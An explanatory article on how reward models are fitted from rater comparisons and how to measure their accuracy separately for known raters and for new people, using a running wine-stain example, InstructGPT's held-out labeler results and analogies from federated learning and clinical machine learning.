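# Known raters and new people: what a reward model can predict about people who did not train it

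## What a reward model learns from its raters, and the two kinds of new case

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how much people would like the response. Language model developers use reward models because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write down what makes an answer good. Developers collect these picks from a group of raters, fit the reward model to them, and use its scores to train a chatbot or choose among its drafts. Nearly everyone who later uses the chatbot was never a rater. A single accuracy figure may measure how well the scores fit the raters or how well they fit these other people, and the two can differ.

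For example, four raters, Ana, Bo, Cem and Dita, see the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" and two responses, a single sentence and a six-step guide. Ana, Bo and Cem choose the long response, while Dita chooses the short one. Eli, who has never labelled anything but will use the finished chatbot, also likes short answers.

### From comparisons to a score

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the best-known early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

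Rater pools have grown since. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Three to five of them judged each pair on a six-step scale that ran from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". The team then kept the three judgments that lay closest together and threw out any pair on which those three were more than two steps apart. Under that rule, if three raters mark the long answer to the wine question "better" and Dita marks the short one "better", Dita's label is removed before training starts. A cleaned dataset can therefore contain much less disagreement than there was among its raters. From here on, we assume Dita's label stays in.

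To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two responses, $r$ is the reward model's score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y$. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 3 for $y$ gives 0.95. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of choice that leads to this formula. A person perceives each response's score plus a random error and picks the response with the higher total. The errors follow the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed.

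A reward model's prediction about which of two answers a rater will prefer depends only on the gap between their scores. Adding 100 to the scores of both wine answers doesn't change the prediction, so a score means nothing by itself. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran one reward model over three public datasets. The responses that raters had preferred averaged 17.06 in one dataset and −4.23 in another, and the team warns against ranking the datasets by those numbers.

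Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters until the observed choices become as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the average, over all comparisons, of

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater turned down. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

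Suppose that partway through training the long wine answer scores 1.2 and the short one 0.4. The gap of 0.8 puts the probability of choosing the long answer at 0.69. Ana chose it, so the loss on her comparison is −log 0.69, or 0.37 (using natural logarithms). Dita chose the short answer, so the loss on hers is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Each comparison pushes the gap toward the rater's choice with a force equal to the probability the model gave the other answer. The three votes for the long answer each widen the gap with a force of 0.31, for a total of 0.93, while Dita's vote narrows it with a force of 0.69. The gap therefore grows until the forces balance, which happens when the probability is 0.75 and the gap is log 3, or about 1.1.

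So the model learns the vote share. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that a sufficiently flexible model always does this for a pair that stands alone.

Developers can use the finished score to pick the best of several drafts when the chatbot answers. They can also use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. According to Zeng and colleagues, this process ideally ends with each response's new probability proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot started out equally likely to give either wine answer, then at $\beta = 1$ it gives the long one three times as often, which matches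 the raters' split. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000 to one, so Dita and Eli almost always get the six-step guide even though the raters favored it only three to one.

The raters may not belong to the project that uses their choices. For the last stage of training, Chang and colleagues at Amazon used an existing open reward model and collected no new human labels, so their own model took on whatever tastes had gone into that reward model.

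### One score for everyone, or one for each person

The model in the wine example is *user-blind*, meaning it gives the long answer the same score whoever is asking. A *user-aware* model also takes into account who the person is, so it can predict opposite choices for Ana and Dita. Training one on comparisons requires little extra information. The method in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) needs only an anonymous ID on each label that shows which rater gave it.

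What a user-blind model estimates is an average over people. With $H$ standing for a person drawn at random from the population,

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{H}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x, H)\big]$$

The term inside the brackets is one person's probability of choosing $y$, and it is rarely 0 or 1. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They took the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called a response "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Ten people is a small group, but it is unsurprising that people change some of their answers when they repeat a questionnaire.

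If Ana, Bo and Cem each have a 0.9 chance of choosing the long answer on any given day, and Dita has a 0.1 chance, the average is 0.7. Barreto and colleagues turn the difference between the average and the individual into a game. A player picks a response, and then one of the four raters, chosen at random, judges it. The player's best strategy is always to pick the long answer, which succeeds 70% of the time. If the player learns who the judge is before picking, the success rate rises to 90%. This 20-point gap comes from not knowing who will judge, and it would be zero if all four raters agreed. In that case a user-aware model could be the worse choice, since it may need more training data to do equally well.

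The error from pooling is larger for some raters than for others. A prediction of 0.7, for example, is off by 0.2 for Ana and by 0.6 for Dita. Li and colleagues prove that when a larger and a smaller group disagree, the pooled estimate is always further from the smaller group, and that this distance increases as the larger group grows. With an even split, the two scores converge. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who wants formal replies and another who wants casual ones, where the shared score satisfies neither.

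A user-blind score can't distinguish Dita's settled taste from wavering. A value of 0.7 fits these four people and four people who each choose the long answer seven times in ten equally well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method as treating annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth.

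When raters really do differ, fitting one score amounts to holding a vote, and the voting rule has a name. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that Bradley-Terry training on pooled raters ranks responses by Borda count, the share of comparisons that a response wins against a randomly drawn rival. (The result assumes unlimited data and a separate, unconstrained score for each response.)

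The rule makes the outcome sensitive to who is in the pool. If there were a third wine answer, with three sentences, Ana, Bo and Cem might rank the answers long, medium, short, while Dita ranks them medium, short, long. The long answer would win 75% of its comparisons and the medium one 62.5%. If Eli, who shares Dita's ranking, were a fifth rater, the long answer would drop to 60% and the medium one would rise to 70%. The medium answer would then have the top score, although three of the five raters would still prefer the long one.

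### New comparisons and new people

Training data cover only a small part of what a reward model will have to score. Halpern and colleagues say the model must generalise in three ways: to responses nobody evaluated, to prompts nobody evaluated, and from the sampled annotators to a broader population. Ana's choice between two answers about train tickets is a new case in the first two ways, while Eli's choice on the wine question is new in the third.

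Barreto and colleagues make the distinction exact. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the target population, meaning everyone whose choices the model should predict, and let $\hat{\mathcal{H}}$ be the set of raters, a part of that population. A distribution $\mathcal{D}$ draws a person $H$, a prompt $X$, two responses $Y$ and $Y'$, and the person's choice $Z$. The predictor $c$ outputs a probability, and $\ell$ is the loss from above. Intra-user generalisation means making the first of these quantities small, and inter-user generalisation means making the second small:

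$$L_{\text{intra}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(c(H,X,Y,Y'),Z) \,\big|\, H \in \hat{\mathcal{H}}\big]$$

$$L_{\text{inter}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(c(H,X,Y,Y'),Z)\big]$$

The second line carries no condition on $H$. It averages over the whole population, raters included, which is easy to miss given the name. If $\rho$ is the probability that a randomly drawn person is a rater, and $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on people who never were, then

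$$L_{\text{inter}} = \rho\, L_{\text{intra}} + (1-\rho)\, L_{\text{new}}$$

If the five people in the example are the entire population, then $\rho = 0.8$. Suppose a user-aware model has learned each rater's probability on the wine question perfectly. Its expected loss on the raters is 0.33, which is not zero because even Ana doesn't always make the same choice. The model has no information about Eli, so it predicts the average probability of 0.7 for the long answer. His true probability is 0.1, so the expected loss on him is 1.12. The inter-user loss is 0.48, which is better than the 0.69 from a coin-flip prediction, even though the model does much worse than a coin flip on Eli, the only new person.

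With 40 raters in a population of a million equally weighted users, $\rho$ is 0.00004, so the inter-user loss and the loss on new people are practically equal. A dataset of 100 people, 80 of whom supplied training labels, is much closer to the five-person case, and anyone who wants to know about new people there should estimate $L_{\text{new}}$ directly. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) measures accuracy separately for the two groups. *Seen accuracy* is the share of new comparisons predicted correctly for people in the training data, and *unseen accuracy* is the same share for people whose data was not used in training.

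Barreto and colleagues' bound on the error depends on the number of raters as well as the number of labels. They also write that the usual practice of ignoring who the user is achieves neither kind of generalisation. That fairly describes what a user-blind model can represent, but such a model can still be scored on both. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained user-blind reward models on four of them, and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labelers in the training set and 69.6% for those left out.

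### What is known about the newcomer

How well any model can predict Eli depends on what it has to go on, and there are three situations.

**When nothing is known about Eli**, a user-aware model does best by predicting the average. Chen and colleagues suggest placing such a person at the average of all the users seen in training. Li and colleagues train a generic user profile by running the same comparisons through the model a second time with the rater's identity blanked out.

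They tested this on a larger version of the wine example, using data from ten annotators of Reddit summaries, relabelled so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. Their method trains the language model directly on the comparisons and leaves the reward implicit. For the three who preferred shorter summaries, the model learned to write nothing, which is the right output given their preference. For an unknown user, who like Eli has no history, it followed the majority. Its summaries were about as long as those of an ordinary model trained on the pooled data, and longer than those of the model both had started from.

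**Only traits are known**, such as age or country, or perhaps a sentence of self-description. The model can then average over just the raters who share a trait with the new person. Say Dita is 71, Eli is 68, and the other three raters are in their thirties. A model that uses age would correctly guess that Eli wants the short answer, but it would base that guess on Dita alone. A second older rater with the opposite preference would cancel it. Traits help only to the extent that people who share them make similar choices, and Eli may be an exception in any group.

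**The person has labelled a few comparisons.** These labels form an adaptation set. Barreto and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both keep what the model learned from all the raters together fixed, and fit only a small set of personal weights to the new person's labels.

A simple calculation shows why so little data can be enough. Suppose a population has two kinds of people: three-quarters choose longer answers with probability 0.9, and one-quarter choose them with probability 0.1. Before Eli labels anything, the probability that he picks the long wine answer is 0.7. If he chooses the shorter response in one comparison on another topic, the probability falls to 0.3 by Bayes' rule. After three such comparisons it is about 0.10, nearly the same as if we knew he was the second kind of person.

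The speed comes from assuming that Eli is one of two familiar kinds and that he chose by length. But he may have passed over the long answers because they were full of brand names. If none of the four raters cared about brand names, the model may have no feature for them, in which case it will treat his labels as evidence that he prefers short answers.

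## Reading a published accuracy figure: which people were tested

Suppose a paper reports that its reward model correctly predicts 72% of held-out preferences. The figure might describe new choices by Ana, Bo, Cem and Dita, whose earlier choices trained the model. It might also describe the choices of people like Eli. "Held-out" fits both cases, so a reader has to work out which one applies from the description of the data. Five questions usually settle it:

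1. Did the team hold out labels or people? If it set aside a random 5% of the comparisons, the same raters appear in training and in the test, and the score is a seen accuracy.
2. Does the dataset have rater IDs? Without them, nobody can hold out people afterwards.
3. How many raters were there, and how evenly did they share the work? A pool of 50 in which five people did half the labelling is a smaller sample than it looks.
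4. How did the team select and train the raters? People who passed a test of agreement with the researchers probably resemble one another more than the chatbot's users do.
5. Does a test label record one person's choice or a majority vote?

The last question can change a score by itself. On the wine question, a model that favors the long answer predicts three of the four raters correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. If the dataset stores only the majority vote, the same model scores 100%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect in real labels. Single labels from hired labelers matched the choices of OpenAI's researchers 72% of the time, and the majority label of three labelers matched them 77% of the time. Majority labels are less noisy, but a high score against them doesn't show how often the model is right about Dita.

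### Six datasets

The answers vary a lot between well-known datasets. Stiennon's team released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In *WebGPT* (2021), contractors compared answers that a language model wrote with the help of a web browser. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. The ratings in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, come from GPT-4. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that they often conflict with the scores of an independent reward model. MultiPref, which Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used in *ResponseRank*, has four human labels on every comparison. The table also includes OpenAI's data for InstructGPT, which the company never released.

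| Dataset | Raters | Selection and training | Rater IDs | What a label records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Upwork freelancers and workers from two labelling firms | Researchers trained them to agree with the researchers' own judgments | Yes | One person's choice |
| *WebGPT* | 56 contractors, five of whom gave about half the data | Paid trial, then monitoring of agreement | Not in the public files | One person's choice |
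| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | About 20 people gave roughly 80% of the data | Spot checks of their writing, with no agreement filter | Not in the public files | One person's choice, in a conversation that person helped write |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | About 40 contractors | Screening test that included agreement with researchers | Yes, but inside OpenAI | Usually one person's ranking |
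| UltraFeedback | No people; GPT-4 gave the ratings | None | None | A language model's rating |
| MultiPref (Kaufmann and colleagues) | 227 crowdworkers | Two experts and two ordinary workers per comparison | Yes | Four separate choices; a majority vote in the official test set |

Outsiders can split the data by rater only for the Reddit summaries and MultiPref. Li and colleagues, for example, picked ten of the Reddit annotators for their experiment on summary length. Measuring accuracy on unseen raters with MultiPref requires the individual labels, because the official test set keeps only the majority choice and ignores ties. PRISM and Community Alignment, which have many more raters, are better test beds. UltraFeedback has no human raters to hold out, so Barreto and colleagues had to create synthetic ones to use it.

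Head counts can also overstate how widely the work was spread. *WebGPT* had 56 contractors, but the five busiest did half the work. If those five split their half evenly and the other 51 did too, two labels picked at random would come from the same person about one time in 18, as they would if 18 people had shared all the work equally. A model can do well on most of that dataset by learning the tastes of a handful of contractors.

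### Why the two abilities get confused

The usual way of making a test set does not separate known raters from new people. Anthropic's team put 95% of its comparisons in the training set and 5% in the test set. Stiennon's team held out about 5% of the Reddit posts. Both splits are sensible tests of whether a model can handle new text, but neither keeps any rater out of training.

The word "user" can also cause confusion. Ouyang's team split the InstructGPT prompts by user ID, so that nobody with prompts in the training set also had prompts in the test set. Those users were the OpenAI customers who wrote the prompts. The split did not separate the raters, who were contractors hired to rank the responses, though a reader could easily take it for a test on new people. User-aware models can also lack a test on new people. Barreto's team points out that variational preference learning, a method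 that could in principle serve new people, has a published score only for known users.

The mistake is hard to correct later if rater IDs are missing. Every labelling platform records who gave each label, because it has to pay them, but the released data often leaves this out. Researchers can then only split the data at random.

Averaging scores removes more information. HelpSteer, an earlier dataset from the makers of HelpSteer3-Preference, had several annotators score each response, and *When Data is the Algorithm* criticises HelpSteer's use of mean scores as simplistic. If a file contains only the mean of four opinions, it has no choice by Dita to predict, whether or not she was a rater. A model can then generalise to new means, which is a third, less demanding ability.

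The familiar assumption behind all of this is that raters' disagreements are just noise. If that were true, a new label from Ana would test the model as well as a label from Eli, and there would be little reason to record who gave each label. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on this assumption serves an "average user" who may not exist.

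Some teams had good reasons to work this way. Stiennon's team wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired labelers because the researchers couldn't do all the comparisons themselves. By that standard, a labeler stands in for a researcher, and a labeler who disagrees with the researchers has made an error. Testing the reward model on new labelers would mostly show whether they had been trained well.

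Quality control can then make the assumption look true. *Safe RLHF* (2023) checked at least 10% of each batch of labels and accepted the batch only if the researchers agreed with at least 90% of the labels checked. It didn't require 100%, partly because that might add the researchers' own biases to the data. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about harmful and harmless answers, relied on 70 full-time workers from one company, whose questions went to the research team almost daily for two months. Procedures like these are useful for judging whether an answer contains bomb-making instructions, but less suitable for finding out how people differ over the length of an answer about wine stains.

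Anthropic's team, by contrast, chose workers for the quality of their writing and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. Its researchers agreed with these workers about 63% of the time, compared with 74% for the researchers and labelers in *WebGPT*. Selection probably explains some of this difference, but not all of it, because the tasks were also different.

### How much a random split can hide

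Geva, Goldberg and Berant warned about this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), before reward models for chatbots were common. They trained BERT, a small language model by today's standards, on each of three datasets: OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which contain multiple-choice questions, and MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

"Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?" first added the annotator's ID to each example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been due to chance. The paper then used BERT to predict who had written each example. BERT recognised the busiest annotators of CommonsenseQA well but those of MNLI poorly.

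The main experiment compared a random split of the data with one that put all the examples from five less active annotators into the test set and kept those people out of training. The team repeated the second split with five different groups of annotators for each dataset.

On OpenBookQA, the model did 12 to 23 percentage points worse on every group of new annotators than on a random split of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, ranging from a 9.5-point loss to a 6.5-point gain on CommonsenseQA, with large error margins, and from a 4.6-point loss to a 2.5-point gain on MNLI.

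To check whether new annotators had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues ran a further test on each dataset's five most productive annotators, holding out one at a time. They moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training set and removed other examples to keep its size the same. If the questions were just hard, this should have made little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points for all five annotators, so the lack of training examples from them had caused much of the problem. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed. MNLI was much larger, with 380 annotators and over 400,000 examples, compared with 84 annotators and about 5,500 examples in OpenBookQA. The team advised dataset makers to use different annotators for training and testing.

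The 23-point figure isn't a forecast for reward models. Geva's annotators wrote the questions, so a model could pick up their phrasing and habits. Preference raters mostly judge text that someone else wrote, and choosing one of two answers reveals much less about the rater.

Anthropic's data fall somewhere in between, because the workers wrote their own side of each conversation. A reward model could in principle learn to predict a prolific worker's taste from their writing style, without ever seeing an ID. With a random split, correct predictions made this way would count towards the accuracy figure.

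### InstructGPT's held-out labelers

The five-group test by Ouyang's team is still a natural comparison for scores on new people. The team gave the groups roughly equal amounts of data and trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters, leaving out each group in turn and using three random seeds.

The two accuracies are 72.4 ± 0.4% for labelers in the training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9% for the held-out group. The appendix gives them in the same order but calls them the "inter- and intra-group" accuracies, which would mean the models did better on new labelers than on the people who had trained them. The main text states which labelers each number belongs to, so the two terms are most likely swapped in the appendix.

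The gap is 2.8 points. If the ± figures are 95% intervals, like the error bars elsewhere in the paper, chance alone would not easily produce a gap that large. But with forty contractors, each group had only about eight people, so a different forty could have given a noticeably different gap. Most comparisons also had only one labeler, so the team couldn't compare familiar and unfamiliar labelers on the same pairs of responses. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in what they labelled.

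In a separate test, the team hired new labelers from the same vendors to judge the finished chatbots. These labelers had provided no training data, but they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did. This is good evidence that InstructGPT was an improvement for people beyond its own raters. It is weaker evidence about the reward model, because the choice was often easy. The training labelers had preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction. Dita and Ana would probably both prefer an answer about wine stains to a list of further questions about them, whatever they think about length.

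The new labelers agreed with each other more often than the training labelers did (77.3 ± 1.3% versus 72.6 ± 1.5%), even though only the training labelers had gone through screening. The new group may have judged easier comparisons.

Agreement also shows how much room the reward model had to improve. Say a share $q$ of labelers prefers the more popular response in a pair. Two random labelers then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, while a user-blind model can be right about at most a share $q$ of them. An average agreement of 72.6% puts the ceiling for any user-blind model somewhere between 72.6% and 83.6%. It is at the bottom of that range if labelers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on all the rest, and at the top if every pair divides them 84 to 16. So at 72.4%, the reward model predicted a labeler about as well as another labeler would have. (The comparison is rough,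 since the team dropped ties before training.)

Both groups of labelers were a narrow slice of the public. To become a training labeler, a candidate had to flag sensitive text and rank responses much as the researchers did, write good answers to delicate prompts, and say which topics or cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech about. The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking. Those who passed got detailed instructions and a chat room for questions, and their job was to infer what each prompt's writer wanted rather than choose what they would like themselves.

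Nineteen of them answered an anonymous survey. About three-quarters were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a degree, and none was 65 or older. Eli, at 68, would have been new to this model and older than anyone who answered the survey.

### What a small gap shows

A gap of 2.8 points doesn't show that the reward model captured new people's individual preferences, because it didn't capture those of its own raters either. A user-blind model can't store the fact that Dita likes short answers, so it can't lose that information when Eli replaces her.

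In a large population with the same mix of tastes as the four raters, always favoring the longer response would be right 70% of the time, as in the guessing game, and knowing each person's taste would raise that to 90%. A user-blind model would score 70% on both the raters and new people, so its gap would be zero. A user-aware model would score 90% on the raters. With no information about new people's tastes, it would predict the majority preference for them and score 70%, a gap of 20 points. Choosing the model with the smaller gap would therefore mean choosing the user-blind model, which is less accurate for the raters and no more accurate for new people.

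A user-blind model does show a gap when the new group's average taste differs from that of the training group. If half of the new people liked short answers, the model that always favors the longer response would be right only 50% of the time on them. OpenAI's 2.8-point gap therefore mainly reflects the difference in average taste between about 32 labelers and about eight others. All of them had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the averages should be close, and they were. Ouyang's team similarly noted that the models generalise to held-out labelers "drawn from the same set as the training labelers".

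The 69.6% figure doesn't show how the errors were distributed across the held-out labelers. The model might have been right about 70% of the time for each of them, or 90% of the time for most and 10% of the time for a few. The difference matters a great deal to those few, and a breakdown by labeler would have shown which case was true.

### Does user-blind training achieve neither kind of generalisation?

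Barreto's team claims that a user-blind model achieves neither kind of generalisation. This looks odd, because one such model correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices of people it had never seen. The team reasons that both kinds of generalisation concern the choices of particular people, whereas a user-blind model acts as if there were a single user with the average preference. The obvious reply is that the average is worth knowing, and that a user-blind model can estimate it well.

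The loss can be split into parts to show how much of each position is right. For one comparison, let $p_H$ be a person's probability of choosing the first response, $\bar p$ the average of $p_H$ over the population, and $c$ the model's prediction. The expected loss of a user-blind model is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[h(p_H)\big]}_{\text{wavering}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_H \,\|\, \bar p)\big]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, c)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

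Here $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability is from another. The first part comes from people's own inconsistency, and no model can remove it. The second comes from differences between people, and no user-blind model can remove it, however much data it has. Only the third shrinks as the model gets better at estimating the average.

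In the population above, $\bar p$ is 0.7. Suppose the model predicts 0.75, the share of votes the long wine answer received. Wavering then contributes 0.325 to the loss, disagreement 0.286, and estimation error 0.006. The reply is right about estimation error, since the model's estimate of the average is nearly perfect, but Barreto's team is right about disagreement, which adds more than forty times as much to the loss.

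Which part matters depends on what the score is for. A developer who has to choose one default answer for everybody needs $\bar p$ and can't use more. If a developer can give Eli and Ana different answers, staying user-blind gives up the middle term.

The reply also depends on the raters representing the people the developer cares about, and Ouyang's team says its contractors did not. Even with a representative pool, an accuracy figure wouldn't show whether the model estimates the average well, because accuracy depends only on which response the model favors, so predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same.

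A better check is to collect the comparisons on which the model predicts about 0.7 and see whether people chose the favored response 70% of the time. Anthropic's team ran this kind of check on its pooled labels by plotting accuracy against the difference in scores. The check can still miss errors, because people might split 50 to 50 on half of the comparisons predicted at 0.7 and 90 to 10 on the other half.

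Finding this out takes several labels on the same comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which trains models to match the share of people who prefer each response, uses only data with at least two independent judgments per comparison. Many open datasets don't qualify, including some with diverse annotators, because each annotator rated different responses. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons wouldn't qualify either, because only one contractor labeled each one.

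## Splitting the data to score known raters and new people separately

A team that knows which rater gave each label can measure how well a reward model predicts both known raters and new people in one experiment. The method comes from federated learning, in which many phones or other devices train one shared model without sending their data to a central server. Most devices never take part in the training, so developers need to know how well the model works for their owners. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues, 2021) proposed splitting the data three ways to measure this.

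### The three-way split

For preference data, the procedure is:

1. Pick some of the people at random, say 20%, and take all their labels out of the training data.
2. Hold out some labels, again say 20%, from each remaining rater.
3. Train the reward model on the rest.
4. Measure accuracy on the training labels, on the raters' held-out labels (seen accuracy) and on the held-out people's labels (unseen accuracy).

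The *out-of-sample gap* is the drop from training accuracy to seen accuracy, and the *participation gap* is the drop from seen accuracy to unseen accuracy. Yuan's team defines both gaps as differences in loss, which rises as accuracy falls, so they subtract in the opposite order.

Suppose 1,000 raters have given 50 labels each. The team holds out 200 people and 10 labels from each of the other 800. That leaves 32,000 labels for training, 8,000 for measuring seen accuracy and 10,000 for measuring unseen accuracy. The model correctly predicts 78% of the training labels, 72% of the held-out labels from the 800 raters and 66% of the labels from the 200 held-out people, a drop of 6 points at each step.

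Splitting the labels at random would have given a score of about 72%, because almost every rater would have had labels in both the training and test sets. That score would have been accurate for known raters but 6 points too high for new people.

Holding out people alone would have produced the 78% and the 66%, but not the 72% in between. The team would have seen a drop of 12 points without knowing whether new people or merely new comparisons had caused it. If seen accuracy were 77%, nearly all of the drop would come from the change of people. If it were 67%, the model would be almost as bad at predicting its own raters, and the main problem would be overfitting to the training labels. The two gaps always add up to the whole drop:

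$$A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{unseen}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{seen}})}_{\text{out-of-sample gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{seen}} - A_{\text{unseen}})}_{\text{participation gap}}$$

Wang, Long and Mao (2025) build their theory in *Generalization in Federated Learning* on this decomposition. They note that most studies in their field still cover only clients who took part in training. They also prove that the participation gap is small, on average, if the finished model contains little information about who took part.

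The result depends partly on whether a team averages accuracy over labels or over people. The two averages are the same when everyone has given 50 labels, but in *WebGPT* the five busiest contractors would count for about half of an average over labels. To estimate how well the model will do for a new person, a team should compute each person's accuracy and then average those figures.

The other choice concerns user-aware models, which may get a few labels from each new person before the test. In that case, *unseen* means only that the person was absent from training. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the word for people who supply a few examples at test time. Any accuracy reported for unseen people should therefore include the number of adaptation labels, even if it is zero. *LoRe* (2025) uses four sets of data for this reason: training labels, test labels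 from the same users, a few adaptation labels from new users, and test labels from those new users. Its simulated known users had 45 labels each and its new users had nine, so a gap in accuracy between the two groups could come partly from new users having fewer labels.

### What the split found in federated learning

Yuan's team applied the method to six tasks. In EMNIST, a model reads handwritten characters, and each client is a writer. In the two text tasks, it predicts the next character spoken by a role in a Shakespeare play, or the next word written by a user of the programming site Stack Overflow. The CIFAR datasets contain photographs with no natural owners, so the team grouped similar images into artificial clients. (When researchers instead create clients by varying the mix of labels, the participation gap almost disappears.)

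| Task | Training data | New data, same clients | New clients | Out-of-sample gap | Participation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, digits | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.9% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| EMNIST, digits and letters | 91.8% | 86.3% | 85.4% | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 83.3% | 81.6% | 14.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% | 42.6 | 3.0 |
| Shakespeare | 58.8% | 56.5% | 56.2% | 2.3 | 0.3 |
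| Stack Overflow | 26.4% | 25.5% | 25.2% | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The participation gap was positive on every task, but small. Tasks with a larger out-of-sample gap mostly had a larger participation gap too, but the ratio between the two gaps varied widely. On CIFAR-100, the model lost 42.6 points on new images from the same clients and only 3 more on new clients. On handwritten digits, the total loss was small, and most of it came from testing on new writers. The gaps also appeared when the team trained on all the data in one place, so federated training didn't cause them.

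These numbers are a poor guide to how large the gap will be for a reward model. People who write a 6 differently still agree that it is a 6, whereas Ana and Dita can read the same two answers about wine stains and choose opposite ones. Yuan's team also trained a single model for everybody. A user-blind model like this doesn't learn each rater's tastes, so it can't lose that knowledge when it is used on new people. For personalised models, the team recommends comparing the two groups after fine-tuning the model to each person.

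### The same mistake in medicine

Medical researchers ran into this problem with data from phones and wearable sensors, where one patient can supply hundreds of records. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) compared two ways of testing a model meant to diagnose new patients. A *record-wise* split assigns records to training and test sets at random, while a *subject-wise* split keeps all of a patient's records in the same set.

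In their example, a model predicts from walking speed which of four people have Parkinson's disease. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. In a subject-wise test, the model does no better than guessing. But if each person has ten records and nine of them are in the training set, the model can score 100% on the remaining records by recognising the people instead of the disease. For example, it can learn that anyone who walks at exactly 0.4 metres per second is healthy, because that is the slow healthy person's speed.

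The results were similar for real recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs. The record-wise error was about 2%, however many people the team included. The subject-wise error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with all 30. The team also ran a simulation to compare both estimates with the error on new simulated patients, and the subject-wise estimate was closer.

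Of the 62 published studies the team reviewed, 28 split their data by record. Their median error was 5.6%, compared with 13% for the studies that split by subject. The studies tackled different problems, so the splitting method may not explain the whole difference.

The journal also published *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), an exchange between the paper's reviewers and its authors. Max Little objected that subject-wise scores can be too low. When people differ a lot, removing one person may remove part of the pattern that the model needs to learn. The method also doesn't deal with other confounds. If all the healthy subjects were younger than the patients, a model could pass a subject-wise test by detecting age. Little suggested trying both splits and looking for the cause of any discrepancy.

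Gaël Varoquaux replied that the choice of split should depend on the intended use. A tool for diagnosing new patients needs to be tested on new patients, while a tool that follows one patient over time needs to be tested on that patient's later records. Saeb's team agreed, but added that a subject-wise split estimates the error correctly only if the subjects are a random sample of the target population.

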